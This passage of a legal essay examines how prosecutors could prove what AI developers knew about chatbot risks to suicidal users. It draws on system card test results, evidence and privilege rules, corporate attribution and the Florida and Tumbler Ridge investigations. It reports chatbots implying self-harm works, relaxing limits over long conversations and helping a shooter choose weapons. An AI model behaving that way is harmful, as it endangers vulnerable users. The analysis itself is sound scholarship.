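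These figures help to prove that the company knew many of its users might be suicidal. A company that counts more than a million such users a week cannot describe one of them as an anomaly. But the 0.15 per cent figure measures only the share of users who may be at risk, not how often ChatGPT answered them badly.

The estimate cannot be combined with the test results in the same post to calculate how many people received a bad reply each week. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to make the model fail, and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Applying the 9 per cent failure rate to the estimated 1.2 million people gives 108,000, but the real number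 could be far smaller.

OpenAI probably has a better figure. It reported that the rate of replies falling short of its standards on self-harm and suicide had dropped by an estimated 65 per cent. Calculating that drop requires the rates before and after, so investigators should ask for both, and for the method used to estimate them.

The improvement also shows how weak the older version was. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the August version scored 0.273 on a new mental health test and the October version scored 0.926. On a test of emotional reliance, the score rose from 0.507 to 0.976. OpenAI created both tests for the October update, so the results cannot prove that it had these scores when it released the August version, and they do little to establish recklessness at that point. They are more useful for alleging negligence, because the prosecutor can ask why a company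 that was already studying emotional reliance in the spring had no such test by August.

### Warnings about one person

A flag on the victim's own account links the danger to the victim most directly, but a single flag may be weak evidence. OpenAI compares detecting users at risk to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 1,500 in every million users are at risk, and that the software flags 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 1,350 who are at risk and about 4,990 who are not, so nearly four in five flags would be false alarms. Repeated flags over several weeks would be much stronger evidence, and a flag that a human reviewer had confirmed would be stronger still.

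Since 2026 OpenAI has also kept a more informative kind of record, the "safety summaries" described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). An AI model writes these short notes about earlier signs of serious danger so that ChatGPT can take them into account in later chats. A note about the victim would show that the company's system had connected warnings from separate conversations. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations, so an investigator should check each one against the chat log. OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time, which is another reason to send a preservation request quickly.

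A note or flag that no employee read does not prove that any person knew of the danger. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts use an AI system's predictions as a stand-in for foresight and its safety design as a stand-in for the standard of care. The safety design proposal is easier to accept, since a jury can compare a company's safeguards with those that competent developers used at the time. Treating a software prediction as foresight goes too far for a charge of recklessness, which requires awareness. An unread flag is better used as evidence that the company could have known of the danger, which matters for negligence.

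### What a clean test leaves open

Defence lawyers will often produce a test in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent long conversations and none contains a harmful reply. If the true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, each conversation would have a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no harmful reply. The chance that all 3,000 contained none would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5 per cent, and it would be lower still at any higher failure rate. Statisticians therefore say that the test rules out rates above about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

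A run of *n* clean tests rules out failure rates above about 3 divided by *n* but leaves every lower rate open. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a million similar conversations would include about 1,000 with a harmful reply.

| Clean conversations | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 6 per cent | About 58,000 |
| 300 | About 1 per cent | About 10,000 |
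| 3,000 | About 0.1 per cent | About 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01 per cent | About 100 |

The shortcut works only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. A developer might write 30 scripts and run each 100 times. If a script that passes once nearly always passes, the developer has learned little more than it would from 30 tests, and the limit is close to 10 per cent. Counting messages instead of conversations also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because 3,000 harmless replies may come from only 60 conversations. If every test conversation ended after 20 turns, the results provide very little evidence about the risk after 2,000.

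A prosecutor can also misuse the arithmetic. The limit is the highest rate that the test could not rule out, and the true rate may be zero. After a clean test, a prosecutor could fairly tell a jury that competent staff must have understood that the test could not rule out harmful replies to 1,000 users, but not that the company knew those users would receive them.

Once a test finds a few failures, the staff know that the failure happens and can estimate how often it will happen at the scale of their product. Two failures in 3,000 conversations suggest about 670 in a million, with a plausible range from roughly 80 to 2,400. If 1.2 million people each had one conversation like those tested every week, the central estimate would be 800 failures a week. Each failure would be a harmful reply. Most people who receive one will not die, and nobody has a reliable figure for the share who will.

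### What the system cards of September 2026 report

Developers now publish separate test results for single messages and conversations. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* explains that the company's single-message tests cover users in clear danger, harmless questions and cases where the user's intention is ambiguous. In tests of longer conversations, an AI model plays a user whose character, aims and tactics the company's experts have described.

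Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) shows how much results for single messages and longer conversations can differ. Without a system prompt, the model replied harmlessly to 99.3 per cent of risky single messages about suicide and self-harm, but behaved appropriately throughout only 60 per cent of the longer conversations (margin of error 14 percentage points). On Anthropic's own chat service, where the model has a system prompt with safety instructions, the figures were 100 per cent and 94 per cent (margin of error for the second figure 7 points).

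Drift alone does not explain the gap, because one bad reply is enough to fail a whole conversation and the simulated user tries to steer the model towards harm. Some of the faults were also fairly subtle. For example, some replies discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support, but implied that self-harm works as a way of coping. But Anthropic's reviewers saw the model relax limits it had already set, and the company wrote that sustaining judgment over a long conversation "remains an area for improvement".

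Those margins of error suggest that the test was small, with about 45 independent conversations if they are ordinary 95 per cent margins. The previous model, Fable 5, had a perfect score on the chat service. If its test was the same size, its true failure rate could still plausibly be 6 per cent.

The card could also matter to businesses that build on Anthropic's model, because in it Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards wherever users may be in distress. A business that read this, left the safeguards out and marketed a companion app to lonely people would find it hard to argue that nobody had warned it.

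A weakness that recurs across releases is easier to foresee. In June 2026 Anthropic had already reported some regressions in how Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm, and had largely dealt with them by changing the system prompt. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, released on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but the September card would be the relevant one for a death in October.

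OpenAI now tests for danger that builds up gradually. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) describes tests that use difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, in which typically no single message reveals what the user intends, and reports significant gains over earlier models on all of these tests. In a later note about a different set of tests, OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A prosecutor could quote that sentence against a company that relies on a clean test result.

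A court needs to know the starting rate before it can use a reported improvement. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that safe responses in long single conversations had improved by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm, and by 16 per cent for harm to others. If 50 per cent is a relative improvement, safe responses could have risen from 60 to 90 per cent or from 20 to 30 per cent. A product with the second result would be far more dangerous than one with the first.

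### How the records reach a court

American prosecutors can obtain company records with a search warrant or a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or give evidence. A company cannot refuse by invoking the constitutional right against self-incrimination, because the Supreme Court has held that corporations do not have that right. In England, police can ask a judge for a production order, and some agencies, such as the Serious Fraud Office, can demand documents themselves.

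Florida's investigation of OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University shows what prosecutors ask for first. They had already read the gunman's chat logs. According to Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), they then subpoenaed these records:

- all policies and internal training materials on users' threats to harm others or themselves, and on cooperation with the police, from March 2024 to April 2026, with the date of every change;
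- organisation charts for three dates, the last being the day of the shooting;
- a list of all employees working on ChatGPT, with their roles;
- everything that OpenAI had said publicly about the shooting.

The published list of requested records is a sensible start because it identifies the rules in force and the people to question, but it omits red-team reports, launch reviews, safety flags and complaints. Without these, prosecutors could establish what staff were supposed to do about a threat, but would have trouble proving what anyone knew about the model.

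In a civil case, lawyers get documents through discovery, which English courts call disclosure. Each side must hand over relevant material, and American lawyers can also question the other side's employees under oath before trial. Judges often issue protective orders that forbid the parties from sharing confidential documents. American federal courts disagree about whether such an order can block a grand jury's subpoena for the same documents.

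The prosecutor must then persuade the judge to let the jury see the documents. Courts restrict hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true. But American federal courts usually admit an employee's statement about their own work as evidence against the employer, and English law has a broad exception for business documents. Prosecutors in both countries must also disclose important evidence that helps the defence, so they cannot present one alarming email and withhold 50 careful test reports.

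### What lawyer-client privilege protects

Privilege allows a company to withhold confidential communications with its lawyers made to obtain legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied this to employees' answers to questions from the company's lawyers. It also held that privilege protects the communication and not the underlying facts. An engineer may refuse to reveal what she told the lawyer about a failed test, but not whether the test failed. A separate American rule gives some protection to documents a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit.

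Most red-team reports and launch reviews fall outside these rules, even when a lawyer is copied into the email, because the company writes them to decide whether to release a product. Reports written after an incident are harder to classify. When a hacker stole customer data from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers had a security firm investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. English courts ask whether litigation was the document's dominant purpose. In 2018 the Court of Appeal allowed the mining company ENRC to withhold interview notes from the Serious Fraud Office, because the company had made them mainly to deal with a prosecution it reasonably expected.

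Privilege does not cover communications in which a client uses a lawyer to help commit or conceal a crime. A company that shows the jury a favourable part of a privileged investigation may also have to produce the rest, so a developer that wants to prove how carefully it investigated has to decide whether it is willing to disclose the whole file.

### How courts treat later fixes

Developers usually improve their safeguards after a death, but American federal courts mostly bar prosecutors from presenting the improvement as an admission. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party cannot use measures taken after an injury to prove negligence, culpable conduct or a defect, if the measures would have made that injury less likely. The rule exists so that companies do not leave a danger in place for fear of creating evidence. States have their own versions, and courts have rarely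 had to decide how these rules apply to a criminal charge against a company.

The rule still lets a prosecutor use the fix for another purpose, such as proving that a safeguard was feasible if the company disputes it. A week after its August 2025 statement, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models and introduce parental controls within the next month. If OpenAI told a jury that such measures had been impracticable in April, the prosecutor could answer with that announcement. Many federal courts also admit an analysis of what went wrong, because they treat it as separate from the fix.

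Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the injury in question. The October 2025 update to GPT-5 came after a death that April but before a death that December, so in the December case the prosecutor can use it freely to prove what the company already knew.

England has no equivalent rule. A judge may admit evidence of a later fix if it is relevant and may exclude it if it would make the trial unfair. Such evidence often has modest value, since a company may improve a product because of something it learned only from the accident.

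### Laws that now require records

Several new laws require the largest developers to create or publish safety records. The New York dates and deadlines below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audits.

| Law | When it applies | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | A published safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days |
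| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | A published safety framework, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar records, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Risk assessments, and records and reports of serious incidents |

These laws mostly target catastrophes. The California statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. A suicide after five months of conversation does not fit that definition. Anthropic maintains a compliance framework for the California statute and the European code, but it presents the suicide and self-harm results separately in its card,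 among its general safety evaluations.

The European code comes closest to covering the example. It implements a duty in the EU's AI Act to report serious incidents, and the Act counts a single death as one if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly. A developer that reports such a death creates a dated record that prosecutors elsewhere may want.

Narrower laws may produce more useful evidence. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to publish their protocol for responding to suicidal users. From July 2027 they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Anthropic has published a protocol on suicide and self-harm, and a prosecutor can compare a document like that with what the chatbot did. Britain's Online Safety Act requires the services it covers to keep written records of their risk assessments.

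### How the defence would read the same records

Careful developers try to imagine everything that could go wrong. A list of 400 possible failures will probably include the one that later killed someone, and a prosecutor can show the jury that entry. The defence should show the jury the other 399, because at release the fatal entry may have looked no more likely than failures that never happened.

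Psychologists have good evidence that people judge foreseeability badly once they know that harm has occurred. In an experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, published in 1995, most people who assessed the risk of a flood beforehand thought it too small to justify a precaution, but most of those who were told that the flood had happened thought it negligent not to have taken the precaution. English judges have long warned against the same mistake. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients had been paralysed in 1947 because disinfectant seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass. Lord Denning said that the court "must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles", and the hospital was found not negligent because nobody had known of that danger at the time.

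An expert witness can reduce hindsight bias by reading the records as they stood on the release date, mixed with records from products that harmed nobody, and ranking the risks before learning which one came true. If the expert ranks long conversations with suicidal users near the top, the prosecutor's case becomes much stronger.

The defence will also argue that testing is evidence of care. A company that looks for failures collects more damaging documents than one that never looks, although the second has to explain why it did not test. If juries treated every finding as an admission of guilt, developers would have a reason to test less or write less down. The tests may also make the product look worse than it was, since developers often run them without the safeguards that protect real users. The definition of a failure is also open to argument. When clinicians rated replies for OpenAI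 in 2025, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time about whether a reply was desirable.

I find this defence persuasive for a vague or speculative warning.

Once staff have measured a failure, what they did next becomes the best evidence of their care. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model sometimes described self-harm as effective, changed the system prompt, and reported that this had only partly solved the problem. That record would help the defence before a jury. Managers' conduct would be harder to defend if a launch review showed that they had learned that one in ten long conversations ended badly, postponed a cheap fix and released the model on schedule.

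## Proving what the company knew

A company has no mind of its own, so to prove that a developer knew of a danger, a prosecutor has to prove that particular people knew of it and that their knowledge counts as the company's. The rules for the second step, known as attribution, vary so much that the same emails could help convict a developer in one court and be nearly useless in another.

### Whose knowledge counts

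American federal courts have the broadest rule. As Just Security summarises the Supreme Court's decision in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909), a company is criminally liable for illegal acts that its employees commit within the scope of their employment and at least partly for its benefit. The Court rejected the railway's argument that it could not be guilty of a crime committed by an employee, an assistant traffic manager who had paid illegal rebates to favoured shippers. The employee can be junior, and in 1972 a federal appeal court upheld Hilton Hotels' conviction for something a purchasing agent had done against the company's instructions.

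Homicide, however, is normally a state crime, and states have their own rules. Some follow the Model Penal Code, under which a company is guilty of most serious offences only if its board or a "high managerial agent" authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated them. A high managerial agent is someone senior enough for their conduct to represent company policy, so a junior tester does not qualify.

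The federal rule is easiest to apply when the person who knew of the danger also made the decision. At a large developer they are often different people, and prosecutors may then try to combine what each knew. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank was required to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 but did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. The jury convicted, and the federal appeal court in Boston approved the instruction, reasoning that companies compartmentalize knowledge.

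Some commentators think the bank's case was really about wilful blindness, because the offence also required wilfulness and the appeal court pointed to evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its reporting duties. Other courts have been wary of pooled knowledge. In a civil case in 2010, the federal appeal court in Washington, D.C. refused to let the government use pooled knowledge to prove that the contractor SAIC had knowingly made false claims.

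A federal judge in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, was more receptive in the prosecution of PG&E, a utility charged after a gas pipeline explosion killed eight people in San Bruno in 2010. The judge let prosecutors rely on what employees collectively knew, because the company had a legal duty to prevent the safety violations. A jury convicted PG&E of several of those violations in 2016. A chatbot developer could answer that no comparable law requires it to combine its test results and usage data.

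### England before and after June 2026

English courts traditionally looked for a company's guilty mind only among the people at its very top. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer the full price, because the shop's manager had failed to check the shelves. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the mistake was another person's. The House of Lords held that the manager of one shop among hundreds was "another person", because he was not the company's "directing mind and will". *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026* (Benson, Good and colleagues, 2026) explains that normally only board-level directors or people with ultimate control met this test, and that prosecutors found it harder to satisfy as companies grew. The courts also refused to combine what several people separately knew into a guilty mind.

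Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 widened companies' criminal liability from 29 June 2026. A company is now guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A similar rule had applied to fraud, bribery and other economic crimes since December 2023. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities, or in deciding how to manage them. The manager does not need permission to commit a crime. Benson and colleagues explain that the act only has to be of a type that a manager in that position would ordinarily perform, and a decision to release a model fits that description well.

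According to CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), disputes over who counts as a senior manager will probably depend on the facts of each case rather than on job titles. At OpenAI, the head of ChatGPT would almost certainly qualify, and a tester would not. The head of a companion chatbot at a company with dozens of other products could argue that the chatbot was not a substantial part of the business.

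Section 250 is generous to prosecutors in other ways. The company need not have benefited, and a good compliance programme is no defence, though it may persuade a prosecutor not to charge. But the section attributes an offence and does not create one. The manager must have committed every element personally, including the fault element, so a prosecutor cannot combine one manager's knowledge with another's decision. (Corporate manslaughter has a separate test, based on how senior management ran the company's activities.)

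Which test applies also depends on the date of the decision. A manager's 2025 decision to release a model falls under the old test, but a July 2026 decision to keep it running falls under the new one.

Section 250 has an exception for wrongdoing that took place entirely outside the UK and would not have been an offence by the company itself. Most of the largest developers make their decisions in California, but if a user died in Leeds, a prosecutor would argue that part of the offence happened in England. Benson and colleagues think the exception is narrower than it looks, but no court has yet applied it to an online service.

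### Australia and Canada

Australia's federal Criminal Code lets a prosecutor prove a company's fault from its "corporate culture", meaning the attitudes, policies and practices of the company or the relevant part of it. A company can be at fault because its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or because it failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. Prosecutors have rarely used this rule. It applies to federal offences, while ordinary homicide mostly falls under state law.

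Canada rewrote its rules on corporate criminal liability after an explosion at the Westray coal mine killed 26 miners in 1992. A company can be convicted of an offence that requires knowledge or intention only if a senior officer took part in it, directed others to commit it, or knew about it and failed to take all reasonable measures to stop it. For an offence of negligence, a court may combine the conduct of several employees, but the senior officer responsible must also have departed markedly from the proper standard of care.

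### When nobody saw the whole danger

Suppose a tester finds that the model encourages suicide in one in ten simulated conversations of more than 200 turns. She files a report, but thinks hardly anyone writes that much. A product lead on another floor sees from usage data that 50,000 people have conversations that long every week, many of them late at night. He thinks the safeguards work. The model stays in service and the lonely man dies. The table assumes a charge that requires awareness of a serious risk.

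| Rule | Whose awareness counts | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| US federal rule | Any employee acting within the job | Not guilty, since neither employee saw the serious risk |
| US pooled knowledge | All employees together | Arguable, since the company "knew" both facts |
| Model Penal Code, most serious offences | The board or a high managerial agent | Not guilty |
| England's old test | A directing mind | Not guilty |
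| Section 250 | One senior manager who commits the whole offence | Not guilty, even if the product lead is a senior manager |
| Australia, federal offences | Company culture can supply the fault | Possibly guilty, if the company had a practice of ignoring test results |
| Canada | A senior officer | Not guilty, though a charge of negligence might succeed |

Even where a court allows pooling, the defence has a good argument that it attributes both facts to the company but not the inference connecting them. To be aware of a serious risk, somebody has to conclude that the risk is serious, and here two people each concluded, wrongly but honestly, that it was not. The prosecutor can reply that a competent developer would have brought the two people together, which is a strong argument for negligence but does little to prove awareness.

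Most of the table could be different if the tester had emailed her report to the product lead and he had read it. He would then have known both facts and would almost certainly have recognised the danger. Under the federal rule, his awareness would count as the company's. Under section 250, it would count if he was a senior manager and had committed the offence himself, for example by deciding to keep the model in service.

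A prosecutor should therefore look for evidence of when one person first knew both facts. Meeting invitations, comments on a draft launch review and logs of who opened a report are good places to start. Proof that someone was emailed a report is weaker, because managers often leave attachments unopened. The manager must also have known of the danger when he made the decision, so proof that he learned of it after the man's death is not enough.

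### Knowing that someone will be harmed

A developer with enough users can be almost sure that its product will harm somebody, even if the risk to each user is tiny. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying because of its replies. The developer should expect about ten deaths a year. The chance of no deaths in a year is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or about one in 22,000.

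For knowledge, the Model Penal Code requires practical certainty that the conduct will cause "such a result". If any death counts as such a result, a developer that had done this arithmetic would have killed ten people knowingly, and a knowing killing is generally murder. By the same reasoning, car makers and builders of long tunnels would be murderers, because they can also predict deaths from experience. In a 2012 article on "statistical knowledge", the law professor Kenneth Simons argued that foreseeing that a large activity will harm somebody is less culpable than knowing that one's act will harm a particular person or small group.

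Simons has the stronger argument, mainly because proving knowledge, unlike proving recklessness, does not require deciding whether the risk was justified. If jurors had to decide only whether the developer was practically certain that someone would die, they would never weigh the ten expected deaths against the good that the chatbot does.

The developer does not need to know who the victim will be, however. Someone who plants a bomb on a plane knows that the passengers will die, even without knowing who they are. A developer would come closer to that kind of knowledge if it kept offering its chatbot to users with a certain delusion after tests showed that the chatbot pushed nearly all such users towards suicide. No published test has found a rate anywhere near that high.

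Someone can know much more specific facts about one user and still not know that he will die. Suppose a reviewer had read every message from the lonely man, including his suicide plan. She would have known that he was in serious danger, but not that he was practically certain to die, because most people who think about suicide do not kill themselves. Prosecutors will therefore rarely prove that a developer knew a death would follow. They can more often prove that someone knew a safeguard had failed or a user had a plan, and use that knowledge as evidence that this person was aware of a risk.

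### Wilful blindness

Managers may try to protect themselves by not learning the facts. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning of it. This was a civil patent case, but the Court took the idea from criminal law, and federal courts now use the same test in criminal trials.

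Imagine three managers at developers whose chatbots fail after about 150 turns:

- Two testers tell Anna that long conversations go wrong. She believes them, and orders that all tests stop at 20 turns so that no report will record the problem.
- Ben hears the same warning and believes it, but postpones the longer tests because his budget has run out.
- Carl has never thought about long conversations.

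Anna is wilfully blind, and a court can treat her as knowing that the safeguards fail. Ben is harder to classify because he believed the problem was probably real but delayed the tests to save money, not to stay ignorant. The better charge against him is recklessness. Carl may be negligent. Emails showing why a company shortened or cancelled a test can therefore matter more than the decision itself.

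Wilful blindness can also help a prosecutor when knowledge is scattered across a company. If a senior manager forbade testers to send results to product staff because he expected bad news, that order is evidence against him. But companies also have good reasons to restrict information. A rule that keeps most employees from reading users' conversations protects users' privacy, and a jury should not mistake it for a plan to stay ignorant.

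Prosecutors may overlook that wilful blindness establishes knowledge only of the fact the defendant avoided learning. Anna avoided learning that her chatbot's safeguards fail in long conversations, so she counts as knowing that they do. The doctrine cannot establish that she knew any particular user would die, because she did not believe there was a high probability of that.

### Why helping a crime usually requires intention

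When a user kills someone else, a prosecutor can try to charge the developer as an accomplice. This theory works poorly for suicides because suicide is not a crime in England or generally in the United States, although assisting one often is.

American law usually requires an accomplice to intend the crime to succeed. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1938 that an accomplice must take part in the crime as "something that he wishes to bring about". English law is similar. The Supreme Court held in *R v Jogee* (2016) that an accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and that foreseeing it is only evidence of that intention. The rule is this strict mainly because criminals use the same phones, roads and shops as everyone else. If knowing that some customers were criminals were enough, almost every large business would be an accomplice to a crime.

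Just Security explains the American position by comparing two prosecutions. In 2018 the Justice Department seized Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for prostitution, and charged seven people who had created or run it. Two pleaded guilty, and a jury later convicted three others, though it convicted the co-founder Michael Lacey only of money laundering. The main charges, under the federal Travel Act, required an intention to promote a crime. This is similar to the intention required of an accomplice, though the charges did not technically treat the defendants as accomplices.

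The government charged FedEx in 2014 with conspiring to distribute drugs for illegal online pharmacies. According to the indictment, FedEx kept delivering the pharmacies' parcels after warnings from the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Food and Drug Administration and Congress. The judge reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove FedEx knew of the illegal drugs and intended them to be distributed illegally. Four days into the trial, the government dropped the case without explaining why. UPS, which had faced similar allegations, had already paid $40 million to settle them.

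Just Security draws three factors from the two cases. The last column of the table applies them to an ordinary chatbot developer.

| Factor | Backpage | FedEx | Chatbot developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How detailed the help was | Staff rewrote adverts and coached advertisers on evading moderation | It delivered parcels | The chatbot can give very detailed help, but no employee chooses it |
| Whom the help served | Mainly people advertising illegal services | All customers alike | Mostly lawful users |
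| How far crime shaped the business | It pursued the market after its rival Craigslist left | Illegal pharmacies were a small part of its trade | Very little, unless the product targets people who want illegal help |

Chatbots are unusual on the first factor because they can discuss a particular person's plan and suggest improvements, whereas FedEx delivered sealed boxes. Such detailed advice would be good evidence of intention if it came from a human helper, but from a chatbot it is evidence about the model, which has no intention in the legal sense, and very weak evidence of what anyone at the company wanted. Just Security suggests that prosecutors may one day attribute an AI system's acts to its owner as if it were an employee. That would not solve the problem, because *New York Central* held the railway liable for a crime that an employee had committed, and a chatbot cannot commit a crime.

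*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) also helps developers. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their services. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The case was civil, but if indifference is not enough to make a company pay damages as an accomplice, it is unlikely to be enough for a criminal conviction. In 2025 the Court used the same reasoning when it rejected Mexico's claim against gun makers. Mexico alleged that the makers knew some dealers supplied traffickers, but it had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had helped with.

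A prosecutor can still point to a gap in these cases. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court accepted that a person who actively takes part in a crime while knowing its full extent intends that crime. It expressly left open whether the same is true of a shopkeeper who sells a gun to a criminal, "knowing but not caring" how he will use it. An AI company would be in a similar position to that shopkeeper if an employee read a user's detailed plan for a murder, understood it, and let the chatbot keep helping him.

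Some offences also require less than intention. In New York, a person commits "criminal facilitation" if he believes he is probably aiding someone who intends to commit a crime, and actually helps that person commit a felony. In England, section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 covers a person who does something capable of assisting an offence, believing that the offence will happen and that the act will assist it. Both offences still require a belief about the crime that the developer's staff could hardly have formed without looking at the user's conversations.

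Federal prosecutors do not seem eager to test these limits. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that developers of "neutral tools" who have no criminal intent should generally not be held responsible when others misuse them. He was speaking about cryptocurrency software, but added that the law is "technology neutral". His remarks are policy, not law, and do not bind state prosecutors. A developer that runs a chatbot also keeps far more control over it than a programmer has over code that others download, so a court might doubt that the chatbot is a neutral tool.

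### The Florida State University investigation

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is testing the accomplice theory. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner with murder and intend to seek the death penalty (Schneider, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*, 2026). Uthmeier says the chat logs indicate that Ikner asked ChatGPT which gun to use, which ammunition went with it and when he would find more people on campus (Michigan Public, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, 2026).

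Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier announced an investigation of OpenAI on 9 April 2026 and a criminal one on 21 April. His office relies on a state law under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime may be a principal, and so as guilty as the person who carried it out. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

Florida has to find the fault in people at OpenAI, because ChatGPT is not a person. The state's standard jury instruction on principals requires "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done". No public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the shooting to happen or had heard of Ikner beforehand. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by WPTV that, after learning of the shooting in late April 2025, it identified an account believed to be his and gave the information to the police.

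OpenAI's main reply is that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available on the internet and did not encourage anything illegal. Public availability is not a complete defence, because a person who knowingly tells a murderer which ammunition to buy has helped him even if a shop assistant would have said the same. But it does make an innocent explanation more likely, since thousands of hunters and students presumably ask similar questions. A prosecutor would need to establish whether Ikner's questions, read together, revealed his purpose, and whether any employee read them.

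The April subpoenas will not settle that, although the organisation charts and staff lists would help Florida decide whose knowledge counts. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, think the state is looking for evidence that OpenAI knew of a risk, made design choices despite it and described its product to the public as safer than it was. They compare this with evidence in a New Mexico case where a jury found Meta civilly liable after repeated warnings about harm to children. Such evidence could support a charge of recklessness, but it would not by itself prove that OpenAI intended to help a murderer. Florida's evidence may therefore fit a different offence from the one the state has described.

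Florida has charged a company with homicide before. In 1999 prosecutors in Miami charged the maintenance firm SabreTech with murder and manslaughter over the crash of a ValuJet airliner that killed 110 people. They dropped those charges in 2001, when the company pleaded no contest to mishandling hazardous waste.

The investigation of OpenAI was still open in September 2026, and no charge is publicly known as of early December. On 8 September, Uthmeier proposed a law that would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the proposal shows existing law does not cover the case. A judge need not agree, because legislatures sometimes pass laws to remove doubt about what existing law covers.

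Florida is also suing OpenAI and Sam Altman in a separate civil case filed on 1 June. The state alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe, including for children, and failed to warn users of its dangers. On 28 September Uthmeier asked a judge in Highlands County to pause OpenAI's development of new models until it adds more safety measures. This request is part of the civil suit (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The judge's ruling on it would therefore neither find OpenAI guilty of a crime nor end the criminal investigation.

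### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In the Florida case, OpenAI says it found the account after the shooting. In the British Columbia case, OpenAI staff had reviewed the killer's chats eight months before she attacked her family and a school in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. According to one lawsuit, automated systems flagged her account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Staff debated calling the police but only closed the account, a decision for which Altman later apologised.

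The plaintiffs suing OpenAI say this was not a close decision. British Columbia, which sued on 21 September, alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police. Thirty complaints filed earlier that month by people present at the shooting allege that OpenAI's investigators had found a credible threat to real people, and that the team of Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, overruled them with Altman's approval. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision, and denied that political or public relations concerns played a part. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him.

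No court has decided who is right, and the answer would matter in a criminal case. Under the American federal rule, an investigator's knowledge can count as the company's no matter who made the final decision. In Canada, and in England under section 250, a prosecutor would have to prove what a sufficiently senior person knew. Kwon explained who supervises the investigators, but his statement does not establish whether he or any other executive had seen the chats.

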